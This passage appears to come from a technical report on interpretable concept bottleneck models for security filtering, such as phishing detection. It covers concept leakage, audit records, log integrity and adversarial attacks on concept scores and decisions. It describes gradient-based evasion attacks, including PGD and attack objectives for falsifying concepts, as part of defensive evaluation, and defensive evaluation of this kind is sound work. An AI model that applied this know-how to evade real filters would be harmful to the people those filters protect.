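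To test the method, they left some known properties of the images out of the concept list. They then measured how much the internal values reduced uncertainty about those properties, beyond what the concept labels already revealed.

| Images | Hidden information recovered: standard CBM | Minimal CBM, strongest penalty | Task accuracy: standard CBM | Minimal CBM, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
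| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (computer-drawn scenes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On MPI3D and Shapes3D, the listed concepts contain little information about the answer, and the standard CBM's near-perfect accuracy came almost entirely from leakage. The penalty removed this leakage, but it had much less effect on photographs, and nobody has shown that it would work better on email.

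With a weaker penalty, the measured hidden information on Shapes3D fell to 2.5%, yet the model still classified every image correctly, far more than its concepts could support. The measurement covered floor and wall colour, but the scores may have directly encoded the object's shape, which was the answer. A low leakage figure therefore applies only to the information tested.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader penalty that limits everything the concept scores reveal about the input, I(x ; c), while training rewards what they reveal about the label. An encoder could reduce the penalty by discarding details of the wording and keeping the sender. On the bird photographs, the penalty raised the accuracy of a soft, jointly trained CBM from 70.8% to 72.7%. A measure of how much each score reveals about other concepts fell from 4.69 to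 about 2.0. When the researchers removed the most predictive half of the concepts, that measure rose to about 13 with the penalty and 16 without it. Most of the leakage therefore remained despite the penalty when the concept list was insufficient, as it usually is in security work.

They also found that some ordinary CBMs retained less information about the input than the penalised versions, although the penalty should have the opposite effect. They attribute this to ordinary CBMs also discarding useful information. Whatever the cause, the gain in accuracy is not evidence that the audit record contains less leakage. When the concepts are insufficient for the decision, removing leakage should make the model less accurate, as it did for the Minimal CBM.

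### Running the tests

Evaluators should first measure concept accuracy on held-out data, because this takes little effort and the other tests mean little without it. The data should be recent and come from the organisation's own traffic. Evaluators should report results separately for each concept, including how often the encoder detects the concept when it is present. If 3% of emails request a credential, an encoder that always outputs "no" is 97% accurate without detecting any of these requests. Even high concept accuracy does not rule out leakage. The standard CBM predicted 96.3% of the bird concepts correctly, compared with 95.8% for the strictest Minimal CBM, but the standard CBM leaked more.

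Evaluators can next round the scores to 0 or 1 and measure how much accuracy the model loses. In the opening example, both emails then have the scores 0, 1 and 0 and a logit of 0.5, so the filter blocks both regardless of sender. Before comparing accuracy on a test set, evaluators should retrain the label predictor on the rounded scores. Otherwise, part of the loss will come from giving rounded scores to a predictor trained on unrounded ones. Some loss can also occur even if the scores carry no hidden information, because rounding removes real uncertainty about the concepts. For example, 0.55 and 0.95 both become 1.

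Hard scores can also leak information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless hard concepts captured more of the digit data than expected, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes leakage through hard scores as weaker but real. Six hard scores can distinguish 64 kinds of email. For example, a jointly trained encoder could mark attachment requests as absent when they come from trusted suppliers, and the only sign would be a cluster of concept errors for those senders. Evaluators should therefore break concept errors down by sender, language and any other property that might predict the label.

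A third test uses concepts that should be irrelevant. For a phishing filter, these might be "mentions a day of the week" and "contains a telephone number with an even last digit". The evaluator first confirms that the true labels for these concepts do not predict phishing, then trains the same kind of CBM on them. Any accuracy above guessing comes from leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports such leakage on two artificial datasets whose concepts carried no information about the target. Accuracy was high with soft scores but fell to about 50%, the level expected from guessing, with hard scores.

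This test examines a training method, but the encoder in use has learned different concepts. To examine that encoder, an evaluator can compare how well its attachment-request score alone predicts phishing with how well the analysts' attachment-request labels alone do. If the score predicts better, it contains information that the labels lack. That information could be about the sender, or it could be legitimate detail that a yes-or-no label cannot record, such as how insistent the request is.

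Mutual information, written I, makes the same comparison more general. Let ĉ_i be a concept's score and c_i its true value. The score leaks information about the decision y if I(ĉ_i ; y) > I(c_i ; y), and about another concept c_j if I(ĉ_i ; c_j) > I(c_i ; c_j). Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026) turned these two comparisons into separate leakage measures in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. They report that these measures strongly predict how a model behaves when people correct its concepts, and outperform earlier measures.

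For a suspected cause such as the sender, the method Almudévar and colleagues used is easier to explain to an auditor. Suppose half the test emails come from familiar senders, so the uncertainty about familiarity is 1 bit. A classifier given the true concept labels reduces it to 0.95 bits, and another also given the concept scores reduces it to 0.60 bits. The scores therefore remove a further 0.35 bits, or 35% of the original uncertainty. A weak classifier would underestimate how much the scores reveal about the sender. The figure is also an average over the test emails, so it can be close to zero even if the scores respond strongly to a rare phrase that only an attacker would use.

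The most direct test is to change one fact at a time. An evaluator takes a real email and makes one copy without the attachment request and another with a different sender. The attachment-request score should fall for the first copy and stay the same for the second. In the leaky filter, the score moves by 0.08 when only the sender changes, which shows that the sender is the missing cause.

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, ran a version of this test on images, changing only the areas that do not show a given concept. On the bird photographs, covering the relevant body part changed a concept score by 0.113 on average, compared with 0.107 for covering an unrelated part. The encoder inferred the colour of a covered tail from the rest of the bird. Raman and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from leakage. A tail-colour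 score that depends on the head may contain no extra information about the species, but it is still a poor record of the tail.

Test results depend heavily on how the evaluator chooses the edits. On simple pictures of triangles and squares, a seven-layer encoder identified every concept correctly. Covering a shape moved its own score by 0.500 and the scores of other shapes by only 0.052. But when Raman and colleagues searched for the most damaging change outside the relevant area, the same encoder's scores moved by 1.000, their full range. A set of ordinary edits can therefore show that an encoder is unreliable, but passing it is weak evidence that the encoder would withstand a determined attacker.

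Edits are also hard to use when a concept has no clear location. "Attachment request" usually depends on a sentence or two, but "operational tone" depends on the whole message, so no part of the email can safely be edited without affecting it. For concepts with a clear location, Raman and colleagues found that more varied training data helped. On bird photographs and everyday scenes, training on half of the available concept combinations lowered the average worst movement between natural examples with the same concept label to 0.14. For the phishing filter, the equivalent would be to collect attachment requests from every kind of sender, including genuine requests from strangers and malicious ones from hijacked supplier accounts.

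### Post-hoc models and mislabelled concepts

In a post-hoc CBM, a score may also measure something entirely different from the concept it is named after, while the label predictor still learns to use it effectively. If the score named "striped" actually responds to red, the label predictor can use it as a score for red and still give the right answer.

Schmalwasser and colleagues showed this by replacing the learned label predictor with the correct rule for mapping concepts to classes. Each image showed one object with a known shape, colour and texture, and the dataset had 36 classes.

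| How the concept layer learned its concepts | Concepts correct | Accuracy, learned label predictor | Accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of image | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, visually different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from DINOv3, another vision model | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

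Anyone who looked only at the learned label predictor would have approved all five. The last row also shows that average concept accuracy can be misleading. Grounding DINO often missed concepts that were present, but most concepts are absent from any one image, so a layer trained on its labels could be right 85% of the time and still be almost useless for the decision. An evaluator of a phishing filter can run the same test by fitting a label predictor to the analysts' concept labels and then feeding it the encoder's scores.

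The second row is the main concern when an organisation learns its concepts from a public phishing collection and then filters its own mail. Schmalwasser and colleagues propose a check that needs no concept labels for the new data. They train a classifier to tell the two sources apart and compute 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is its error rate. The result is near 0 when the sources look the same, because ε is then about 0.5, and rises to 2 when the classifier never errs. Across their datasets, this figure correlated with the concept layer's actual errors at more than 0.9. An organisation whose classifier separated public phishing from its own mail with 10% error would get 1.6 and should label some of its own mail before trusting the scores.

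For labels produced by another model, they suggest checking for systematic errors by measuring whether labelling errors correlate with features inside the frozen network. The idea is sound, but the average correlation is a poor guide for choosing a labeller. Grounding DINO had the lowest, and therefore best, average at 0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, yet the model built on its labels did far worse than the others under the correct rule. Different training methods may explain part of that difference.

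### The case for allowing leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against eliminating leakage, because concept lists are nearly always incomplete in practice and a model confined to an incomplete list will be too inaccurate to use. It recommends aiming for "benign" leakage, in which the extra information makes up for what the concepts lack and stays separate from the part of each score that changes when a person corrects the concept. To encourage this, training adds a penalty for wrong decisions made after every concept has been set to its true value.

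The main experiment used 22 of the 112 bird concepts. An independently trained CBM with those concepts identified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid model with 500 extra unlabelled values identified 73.3% and recognised the concepts about as well as the CBM did. Its label predictor appeared to use the concepts in much the same way. On average, 4.31 of its five largest weights for a species matched those of the independent CBM, compared with 4.45 for two independent CBMs trained from different random starts.

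The comparison of weights is less reassuring for an auditor, because hundreds of small weights can decide a case despite five large weights on named concepts. The hybrid was right on at least a quarter of the photographs that the independent CBM got wrong, probably because of the 500 unnamed values.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete concept list prevents any model from fully explaining its predictions, so a leaky model is no worse. This argument conflates why an email is phishing with why the filter called it phishing, which an auditor has to distinguish. An incomplete list does prevent the concepts from explaining why the email is phishing. But scores that contain only information about their concepts still fully explain the filter's decision, even when it is wrong, whereas leaky scores don't.

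The paper also sets aside the objections that matter most in security. It accepts that models may learn misleading shortcuts, but treats this as a general problem of neural networks. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found in an earlier paper, *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, that leaked information can stop human corrections from properly improving accuracy when inputs differ from the training data, and attackers produce such inputs on purpose.

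The defence applies where accuracy matters more than a full account of each decision and nobody is trying to defeat the model, such as in sorting wildlife photographs or suggesting which routine cases an expert should read first. It could also apply to a security team's internal queue, provided that another control makes the final decision. It does not apply to a system whose operators must use the log to justify blocking a customer's payment or releasing a suspicious file. If such a system needs the extra accuracy, its designers can give the additional information its own term in the formula and log that term as "unexplained". The result is a hybrid, but the auditor can see how much of each decision the concepts do not cover.

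Leakage is also useful during development. Mahinpei and colleagues point out that when soft scores predict the label much better than hard ones, experts may need to revise the concept list. In the phishing example, the remedy would again be to add a concept for the sender's verified history with the recipient. The record would then include that history, and an analyst could ask whether it should count for so much.

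### What one record can establish

The record for the supplier's email might look like this:

| Field | Stored value |
|---|---|
| Message | Full copy, including headers and attachment |
| Encoder | Version number and fingerprint of the weights |
| Label predictor | Constant −2; weights 2.0, 2.5 and −1.5; block above 0.5 |
| Time pressure | 0.30, contributing +0.600 |
| Attachment request | 0.61, contributing +1.525 |
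| Operational tone | 0.20, contributing −0.300 |
| Changes by a reviewer | None |
| Result | Logit −0.175, probability 0.456, delivered |

An auditor can recompute the result with a calculator and work out that the filter would have blocked the email if the score for attachment request had been above 0.68 and the other scores had stayed the same.

Even this simple check depends on storing enough digits. If the score had been 0.67, the logit would have been −0.025 and the filter would have delivered the email. If the log kept only one decimal place, the auditor would read 0.7, calculate a logit of 0.05 and conclude that the filter should have blocked it.

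The auditor cannot tell from the three scores alone whether the message really contained an attachment request, so a competent person has to read the stored copy. The auditor also has to rerun the encoder to check that it produced 0.61 from this message. A small difference in the result between computers may be harmless unless it moves the score across the threshold. Linked pages and remote images need stored copies too, since their owners can change them after delivery. If the encoder adds random noise, as Minimal CBMs do in training, the operator should switch the noise off in use or store the random seed.

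A successful rerun does not reveal the sender's influence, because the same encoder leaks in the same way every time. To detect it, the auditor would have to change the sender, run the encoder again and see the score move to 0.69. The organisation should therefore keep the encoder working for as long as it keeps the records, and attach the leakage and editing test results to each version. Legal logging duties partly determine how long it must keep the records.

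### Protecting the log and limiting disclosure

All of this assumes that nobody has altered the record. A common safeguard is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data that changes if anyone alters the data. Each new fingerprint covers both the new record and the fingerprint before it:

h_n = H(h_(n−1), record_n).

Changing the attachment-request score in an old record then breaks every later link. An insider who controls the whole log could recalculate the chain, so the system should regularly send the latest fingerprint to a separate organisation or to storage that the mail team cannot change. Auditors should also compare the number of records with the mail server's count, because a hash chain cannot reveal that a record was never written. It also cannot show that a score was correct when it was stored.

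A detailed record can help attackers as well as auditors. If a service shows users the three concept scores and the exact probability p, a sender can compute the logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), and get one equation from each test email. The formula has four unknown numbers, so four emails with sufficiently different scores are enough to solve for all of them. Even if the service hides the probability, the sender can use the scores to guide each rewrite. A plain "delivered" or "blocked" would give the sender much less information.

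Leaky scores can also reveal private information. Suppose an attacker sends the same text from several addresses and sees a score of 0.61 for one and 0.69 for the rest. The attacker has probably learned which address belongs to a trusted supplier, and therefore which mailbox is worth hijacking.

It is sensible to reserve exact scores for auditors and authorised analysts, and to tell the recipient of a blocked message the main reason in words, such as "asks you to open an attachment". The sender should get as little as the appeals process allows. Coarse bands such as "low", "medium" and "high" are a middle option. They would hide the difference between 0.61 and 0.69 if both fell in the same band, but a patient sender could still find the boundaries between bands. The evaluation team should give its attackers exactly what a real sender would see, then repeat the test with the full scores to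 measure how much a leaked log would help them.

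## Attacks that alter the input

A sender who sees only "delivered" or "blocked" has to use trial and error to find a message that gets through. An attacker with the model's weights can calculate which changes will help, and evaluators can use the same calculation to look for weaknesses before attackers do.

### How a gradient-based attack works

The calculation starts from the gradient, which lists how fast the model's output would change as each number in the input rises. In an image, those numbers are the colour values of the pixels. Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, give the formula for a widely used method, projected gradient descent (PGD):

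x_(t+1) = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇_x L(x_t, y))).

L measures how wrong the model's answer is, given the correct label y. At each step, the attack moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that increases L. The projection Π then pulls back any pixel that has moved further than a fixed limit ε from its original value, so that the image still looks the same to a person.

Tiny changes are enough because their effects add up across many colour values. A photograph 300 pixels square has 270,000 of these values. Suppose the logit changes by 0.001, on average, for each unit of change in one value. Moving every value by 0.005 in the direction that helps the attack would then shift the logit by 270,000 × 0.001 × 0.005, or 1.35. Real networks do not respond in exact proportion, so the attack recalculates the gradient after each step.

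In a CBM, the gradient runs through both stages. For the small phishing filter,

∇_x logit = 2.0 ∇_x(time pressure) + 2.5 ∇_x(attachment request) − 1.5 ∇_x(operational tone).

The attacker does not need to know what any concept means, because the sum automatically favours changes to scores that move easily and have large weights.

Words can't be changed by tiny amounts such as 0.005, as pixel values can, so attackers on text usually use the gradient to rank possible substitutions, then try the most promising ones and check the result. The altered message also has to make sense and still persuade its reader, so results on images are only a rough guide to how an email filter would perform.

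### Three outcomes to test separately

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) notes that a change to the input can target either the decision or the concepts, so an attack can corrupt one or both. The table shows each result for an email that puts the reader under time pressure, asks them to open an attachment and does not read like routine business mail. These facts stay the same in every row, and only the wording changes.

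| Outcome | Time pressure | Attachment request | Operational tone | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.84 | Blocked |
| Wrong decision, plausible concepts | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.48 | Delivered |
| Wrong concepts, unchanged decision | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.56 | Blocked |
| Both wrong | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.06 | Delivered |

When the decision is wrong but the concepts look plausible, the operator has let a phishing email through and the auditor has little evidence to work with, because all three scores are still on the correct side of 0.5. A CBM cannot make two different decisions from identical scores, so this attack has to work through small shifts in soft scores. With hard scores of 1, 1 and 0, the logit would be 2.5 and the filter would block the email. A hybrid model with a bypass is more vulnerable, because an attacker can change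 the decision without changing the concept scores.

*Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) describes an attack of this kind on images. The attack runs PGD against the decision, but checks at each step whether a concept prediction is about to change and, if so, cancels or reverses the pixel changes responsible. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the classifications of models that are not CBMs while a separate explanation method still gave a plausible reason. They conclude that a stable explanation is a misleading sign of a robust decision.

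If the concepts are wrong but the decision is unchanged, the operator notices nothing and the auditor has a false record. The error also affects anyone who uses the concepts for another purpose, such as a mail team that counts urgent messages to detect a new campaign.

An attack that corrupts both the concepts and the decision does the most damage to an investigation. For example, the operator delivers a phishing email that the log describes as a calm business message with no attachment request. Recomputing the decision from the logged concepts gives the same result, so an investigator can find the error only by reading the email. Sridhar reports that small pixel changes to bird photographs can cause this kind of misclassification by manipulating the concept layer, and proposes a hardening method called SPECTRA.

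Most robustness studies report how often the decision stays correct under attack. That figure does not show how often a correct decision has a false concept record behind it, or whether a wrong decision comes with a plausible record or a false one.

### Two early studies

*Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, by Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2023), was an early systematic study of attacks on CBMs. It tested only attacks that make the predicted concepts wrong without changing the decision. The attack searches for a change to the image that makes the concepts as different as possible while the predicted class stays the same and no pixel changes by more than a set limit. In practice, each step increases a weighted sum of two terms, one for changing the concepts and one for keeping the original class.

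The study used three versions of the attack: erasure removes a concept that the model had detected, introduction adds concepts that it had not, and confounding does both. In the paper's medical example, the attack makes a bone spur appear severe without changing the overall arthritis grade, which could lead to unnecessary treatment.

Sinha and colleagues attacked 12-concept models for handwritten digits, as well as models for the bird photographs and knee x-rays that Koh and colleagues had used. They drew 500 test images from each dataset and skipped those on which the model already performed poorly. They tried joint training, sequential training, and a two-phase schedule that trains the encoder alone for the first half and then the whole model together.

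| Model | Erasure: digits | Erasure: birds | Erasure: x-rays | Introduction: digits | Introduction: birds | Overlap after confounding: digits | Overlap after confounding: birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% | 114% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% | 71% | 30% | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Two-phase | 51% | 59% | 54% | 102% | 31% | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Joint, defended | 22% | 32% | 5% | 18% | 13% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
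| Two-phase, defended | 18% | 23% | 1% | 13% | 23% | 0.55 | 0.54 |

Erasure is the share of targeted concepts that the attack removed. The x-ray concepts are graded, so one counted as erased if its value moved by more than 2. Introduction is the number of new concepts as a percentage of the number originally present, so it can exceed 100%. Overlap is the number of concepts in both the old and new sets divided by the number in at least one of them. If a model listed 30 concepts before the attack and 30 afterwards, an overlap of 0.20 would mean that 10 concepts were in both lists.

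An attack whose objective did not target the concepts erased only 4% of them on digits, 1% on birds and none on x-rays. An evaluator who uses only attacks like this could wrongly conclude that the concepts are stable.

Sinha and colleagues also conclude that joint training makes concepts easier to attack than sequential training does. The erasure results support this, but the confounding results on x-rays do not, since confounding moved the average concept value by 0.57 in the joint model and by 1.06 in the sequential one.

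The strength of these attacks is hard to judge. On the bird images, doubling the limit on pixel changes from 0.2 to 0.4 raised the erasure rate from 65% to 99%. The limits for digits and x-rays were 30 and 10, although the paper's formula requires pixel values between 0 and 1. Some of the changes described as "imperceptible" may have been visible.

Robust concept learning, the defence proposed against these attacks, is a form of adversarial training. For each training image, it searches for the small change that causes the largest concept error, then trains the model on both the original and the altered image. The defence greatly reduced concept erasure, especially on x-rays. Its effect on concept introduction in bird images is less certain, because the main results give 23% for the two-phase defended model and the appendix gives 7%. The 23% is probably too high, since the appendix gives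 12% and 14% even when larger changes were allowed.

The defence made the bird models less accurate on unaltered photographs. With joint training, the species error rate rose from 19% to 27% and the concept error rate from 13% to 19%. An organisation would get a record that is harder to manipulate but wrong more often when nobody is attacking. On x-rays, grading became less accurate but concept errors fell slightly.

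A year later, Rasheed and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion about CBMs. They compared a sequential CBM, a joint CBM and an ordinary network, all with identical layers, so that only the training differed. They ran PGD against the predicted class.

On the bird images, the ordinary network was the most accurate both without an attack and at ε values from 0.0005 to 0.001. At 0.005, the sequential CBM was 10.7 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary network and 9.03 points more accurate than the joint CBM, so the joint CBM was less than two points ahead of the ordinary network. On the digit images with ε above 0.1, the sequential CBM was 3.67 points more accurate than the ordinary network and 2.15 points more accurate than the joint CBM.

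Adversarial training reversed the ranking on birds. The ordinary network outperformed the CBMs by about 9%, was more robust to attack strengths not used in its training, and did best against two other attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. Results on digits were mixed. With more concepts in the digit task, the joint CBM performed about as badly as the ordinary network until the fourth added concept, then overtook the sequential CBM, and then fluctuated.

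Rasheed and colleagues argue that a bottleneck filters out irrelevant variation and so makes the output less sensitive to small changes in the input. They assume this filtering in their derivation but don't prove it. An ordinary network also computes its answer in two stages, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee that concept labels will make the gradient smaller. Leakage also casts doubt on their argument because it works against this filtering.

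The sequential CBM may also have seemed robust because PGD missed harmful input changes. A concept score very close to 0 or 1 barely responds to small changes in the input, so the gradient gives the attack little guidance. Rasheed and colleagues tried the other two attacks only on adversarially trained models, so their results do not rule out this explanation.

By late 2024, Sinha and colleagues had warned that CBMs were fragile, while Rasheed and colleagues had called them suitable for security-sensitive applications. These conclusions are compatible. Sinha and colleagues measured attacks that made the concepts false but left the decision unchanged, and they did not test an ordinary network for comparison. Rasheed and colleagues measured only the decision. A CBM could keep more of its decisions under attack than an ordinary network does and still report false concepts.

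### Separating image changes from concept changes

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretable but Fragile* that earlier studies conflict because they mixed different kinds of change and different definitions of robustness. They compared ResNet-50, a standard image network, with a post-hoc CBM built on the same network.

An image generator produced the test pictures. It starts from a list of numbers called a latent code, converts it into a set of concepts and then draws the image. Adding noise to the latent code changes the picture gradually, whereas flipping a concept, such as a wing colour, changes a nameable feature. In both cases, the two classifiers receive only the finished image, so flipping a concept in the generator alters the CBM's input and does not directly edit its concept scores.

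The bird generator used 15 concepts. Zhang and colleagues kept only pictures on which both classifiers agreed before the change, then measured how often the change altered each classifier's answer. The last four rows of the table give results for an optimised attack, which follows the gradient through the generator and classifier together to find damaging changes.

| Change to the generated bird picture | Ordinary network: decisions changed | Post-hoc CBM: decisions changed |
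|---|---|---|
| Random latent change, size 0.1 | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Random latent change, size 0.3 | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| One random concept flipped | 42.7% | 45.0% |
| Five random concepts flipped | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| Ten random concepts flipped | 90.0% | 90.4% |
| Optimised latent change, size 0.01 | 70.5% | 62.5% |
| Optimised latent change, size 0.03 | 92.0% | 76.5% |
| Optimised concept change, size 0.01 | 28.0% | 39.5% |
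| Optimised concept change, size 0.03 | 56.0% | 59.0% |

Under random changes, the CBM's decisions flipped more often in all nine settings. The differences were small, however, and after a correction for nine comparisons, only the difference for five concept flips was statistically significant (p = 0.032). Even that result is tentative, because the test treated five random subsets of 200 pictures as separate measurements, although the subsets could share pictures.

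Optimised attacks gave different results. The CBM withstood latent changes better than the ordinary network did, but concept changes worse. Zhang and colleagues see this as a trade-off in which the bottleneck dampens some variation in the image but gives attackers a new target. They describe the attack as a stress test, not a direct comparison of the two models. If it used 200 images, as the other tests did, the three-point gap in the last row amounts to six images. The gaps for latent changes are stronger evidence of a difference between the models.

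The flip rates in these tests include justified changes as well as errors. Altering ten of a bird's 15 recorded features may make it look like another species, and a good classifier should then change its answer. The same problem would arise if an evaluator removed the attachment request from a phishing email and counted the lower score as a successful attack.

The number of changed concepts was also a poor guide to the effect on the decision. Latent noise of size 0.5 altered about three of the generator's concepts on average and changed 87.8% of the CBM's decisions, while flipping exactly five concepts changed 80.1%. How far the CBM's internal scores moved was a better guide. An alarm that only counts concepts that cross a threshold could miss the more damaging changes.

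On RIVAL-10, a dataset with ten easily distinguished classes and 18 concepts, latent noise changed almost no decisions in either model. Ten concept flips changed about 6% of decisions in both. A comparison on such an easy task provides little evidence about which design is more robust.

Zhang and colleagues also calculated robustness certificates by combining a model's answers to many randomly altered versions of an input. With latent noise of 0.10 on the birds, the ordinary network kept 81.7% of its original answers, guaranteed up to an average change of 0.103, while the CBM kept 77.2%, guaranteed up to 0.092. For concept flips on the birds, the average guarantee was below 0.01 flips for both models, so almost no picture was guaranteed against even one flip. On RIVAL-10, both models averaged guarantees of about 1.8 flips at a moderate noise level.

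### Similar classes and longer concept lists

To see whether the task explained these differences, Zhang and colleagues added classes to RIVAL-10 while keeping the same 18 concepts. Both models were generally more stable when the new classes were unlike the old ones. With ten similar classes added, the CBM was often more stable than the ordinary network under latent noise. In one setting, its decisions changed 6.1% of the time, compared with 8.0% for the ordinary network. Zhang and colleagues suggest that bottlenecks are particularly useful when classes are similar.

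Results in the paper's appendix weaken that advice. When the researchers replaced ResNet-50 with DenseNet-161, the CBM was less stable than the ordinary network on the same enlarged task. Latent noise of size 0.3 changed 10.0% of the CBM's decisions, compared with 6.7% for the ordinary network. The benefit seems to depend on the underlying network as well as on the classes, so the resemblance between phishing and legitimate mail is not enough reason to expect it in a phishing filter.

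The results for longer concept lists are no easier to apply. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to extend the list from 18 concepts to 27 and then 36. After ten concept flips, the decisions changed as follows:

| Concepts in the list | Ordinary network | Post-hoc CBM |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5.79% | 5.74% |
| 27 | 9.42% | 9.29% |
| 36 | 2.65% | 3.11% |

The ordinary network does not use the concept list, yet its results varied slightly more than the CBM's. Most of the variation must therefore come from the generator, which produces different changes when given a different list of concepts to flip. The experiment gives no reason to expect that a longer list would make a CBM more or less robust.

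These results all come from generated pictures and post-hoc CBMs with a frozen network. Zhang and colleagues warn that real images and CBMs trained end to end may behave differently, and that their tests do not replace attacks on pixels. Their work explains why earlier studies could disagree, but it does not show how robust a CBM would be if an attacker rewrote an email.

### A protocol for testing input attacks

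Evaluators should first specify what the attacker knows. Besides testing the phishing filter against attackers with and without access to the concept scores, they should run a white-box test. If the filter uses a public encoder, they should also test an attacker who has the encoder but not the label predictor. The white-box attack should succeed at least as often as the others. If it does not, the attack is probably faulty, and its low success rate is not evidence that the filter is robust.

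A limit on pixel changes has no direct equivalent for files or messages, so evaluators should instead require that the altered attack still works. For ransomware, they can run the altered file in an isolated test environment and check that it still encrypts the test files. For phishing, they can check that the message still makes its request and that any link still leads to the page that collects the credentials. Annotators who do not know the model's scores should also relabel the concepts in each altered message, because a low score for time pressure is correct if the attacker has removed the urgency.

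The attack should aim at the encoder and label predictor together. A general objective is to maximise

a × (error on the decision) + b × (error on the concepts).

The signs of a and b determine which of the three outcomes the attack seeks.

| Outcome sought | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision, plausible concepts | Positive | Negative |
| Wrong concepts, unchanged decision | Negative | Positive |
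| Both wrong | Positive | Positive |

For text, the evaluator can use the same total to rank candidate rewrites. Rounding the scores to hard values leaves the attack with no useful gradient, so the evaluator should optimise against the soft scores, then check the result on the complete filter.

Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, show why an attack on the encoder alone is insufficient. They gave two models the same encoder but different ways of combining its concept predictions. On pictures of five digits, attacking one digit's concept at a time reduced one model's accuracy to below 40%, while the other stayed above 80%. The stronger model tolerates a few wrong concepts because it groups near misses with the class they most resemble. The attack did not target this grouping, and an adaptive attack that did might be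 more successful.

Evaluators should also test an ordinary model with the same encoder design and training messages. They should set both models' thresholds to block the same share of legitimate mail, because a filter that blocks more of everything will also stop more attacks. They should optimise a separate attack for each model and allow the same number of attempts. If one model receives adversarial training, the other should too, since adversarial training reversed the ranking in the bird experiment by Rasheed and colleagues.

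Testers should count original emails, not rewritten versions. If any of a hundred rewrites of one phishing email gets through, the filter has failed on that email. To show with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds on fewer than 2% of emails, testers need at least 149 independently chosen emails, and the attack must fail on all of them. If the attack succeeded on 2% of emails, the chance of 149 failures in 149 attempts would be 0.98^149, or just under 0.05. The result applies only to that attack and that kind of email.

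When comparing two models on the same emails, evaluators should look at the emails on which only one model fails. Suppose that, out of 200 emails, only the CBM fails on 18 and only the ordinary model fails on 10. If the models were equally robust, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 18% of the time, so the test has not shown that either is more robust.

Finally, evaluators should report results for each concept, including concepts that the attack did not target. In tests on traffic signs, Chen and Zhao found that attacking one attribute, such as colour, sharply reduced accuracy on the others, an effect they call attack propagation. They attribute this to regularities in the data. For example, every diamond-shaped sign was white, so the encoder could use shape to infer colour.

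The following invented results show how it might appear in the phishing filter. Each row covers an attack on one concept, using emails the filter originally blocked.

| Concept attacked | Time pressure wrong | Attachment request wrong | Operational tone wrong | Emails delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | 62% | 9% | 41% | 12% |
| Attachment request | 8% | 35% | 6% | 31% |
| Operational tone | 44% | 7% | 58% | 15% |

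Averaging the results across concepts would hide two problems. Attacks on the time pressure score often also change the operational tone score, and vice versa, so the encoder probably relies on some of the same words for both. An auditor should not treat these two scores as independent evidence. The attachment request score is the hardest to falsify, but falsifying it gets the most phishing delivered, so the designers should strengthen that part of the encoder first.

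## Hardening the model and certifying its robustness

One way to measure whether the phishing filter has become more robust is to calculate how far the concept scores have to move before the decision changes. This distance is easy to calculate with a linear label predictor, but it does not show how much the email itself has to change.

### The smallest change in the concept scores

The filter's logit is w·c + b, where c is the list of three scores, w = (2.0, 2.5, −1.5) is the list of weights and b = −2. If an attacker changes the scores by δ, the logit changes by w·δ. Getting the example message through means lowering its logit from 1.65 to 0, so the attacker needs w·δ = −1.65. A change of a given length lowers the logit most when it points directly against w, and it then lowers it by the length of w times the length of δ. Therefore

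smallest ‖δ‖ = logit / ‖w‖ = 1.65 / √(2.0² + 2.5² + 1.5²) = 1.65 / 3.54 ≈ 0.47.

The change is −(1.65/12.5)w, the "smallest combined change" in the filter's first worked example. With more than two classes, the same formula applies to each rival class. The gap between the predicted class's logit and the rival's replaces the logit, and the difference between their weight vectors replaces w. The minimum change is the smallest one found across the rivals.

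### From concept scores to the input

The encoder determines how large an input change it takes to move the scores by 0.47. If it overreacts to one phrase, a single edit may be enough. A Lipschitz constant L limits this sensitivity:

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖.

Any input change that alters the filter's decision must then have a length of at least 0.47/L. This minimum is 0.47 when L = 1 but only 0.0047 when L = 100, so a large distance in concept space guarantees little robustness if the encoder is very sensitive.

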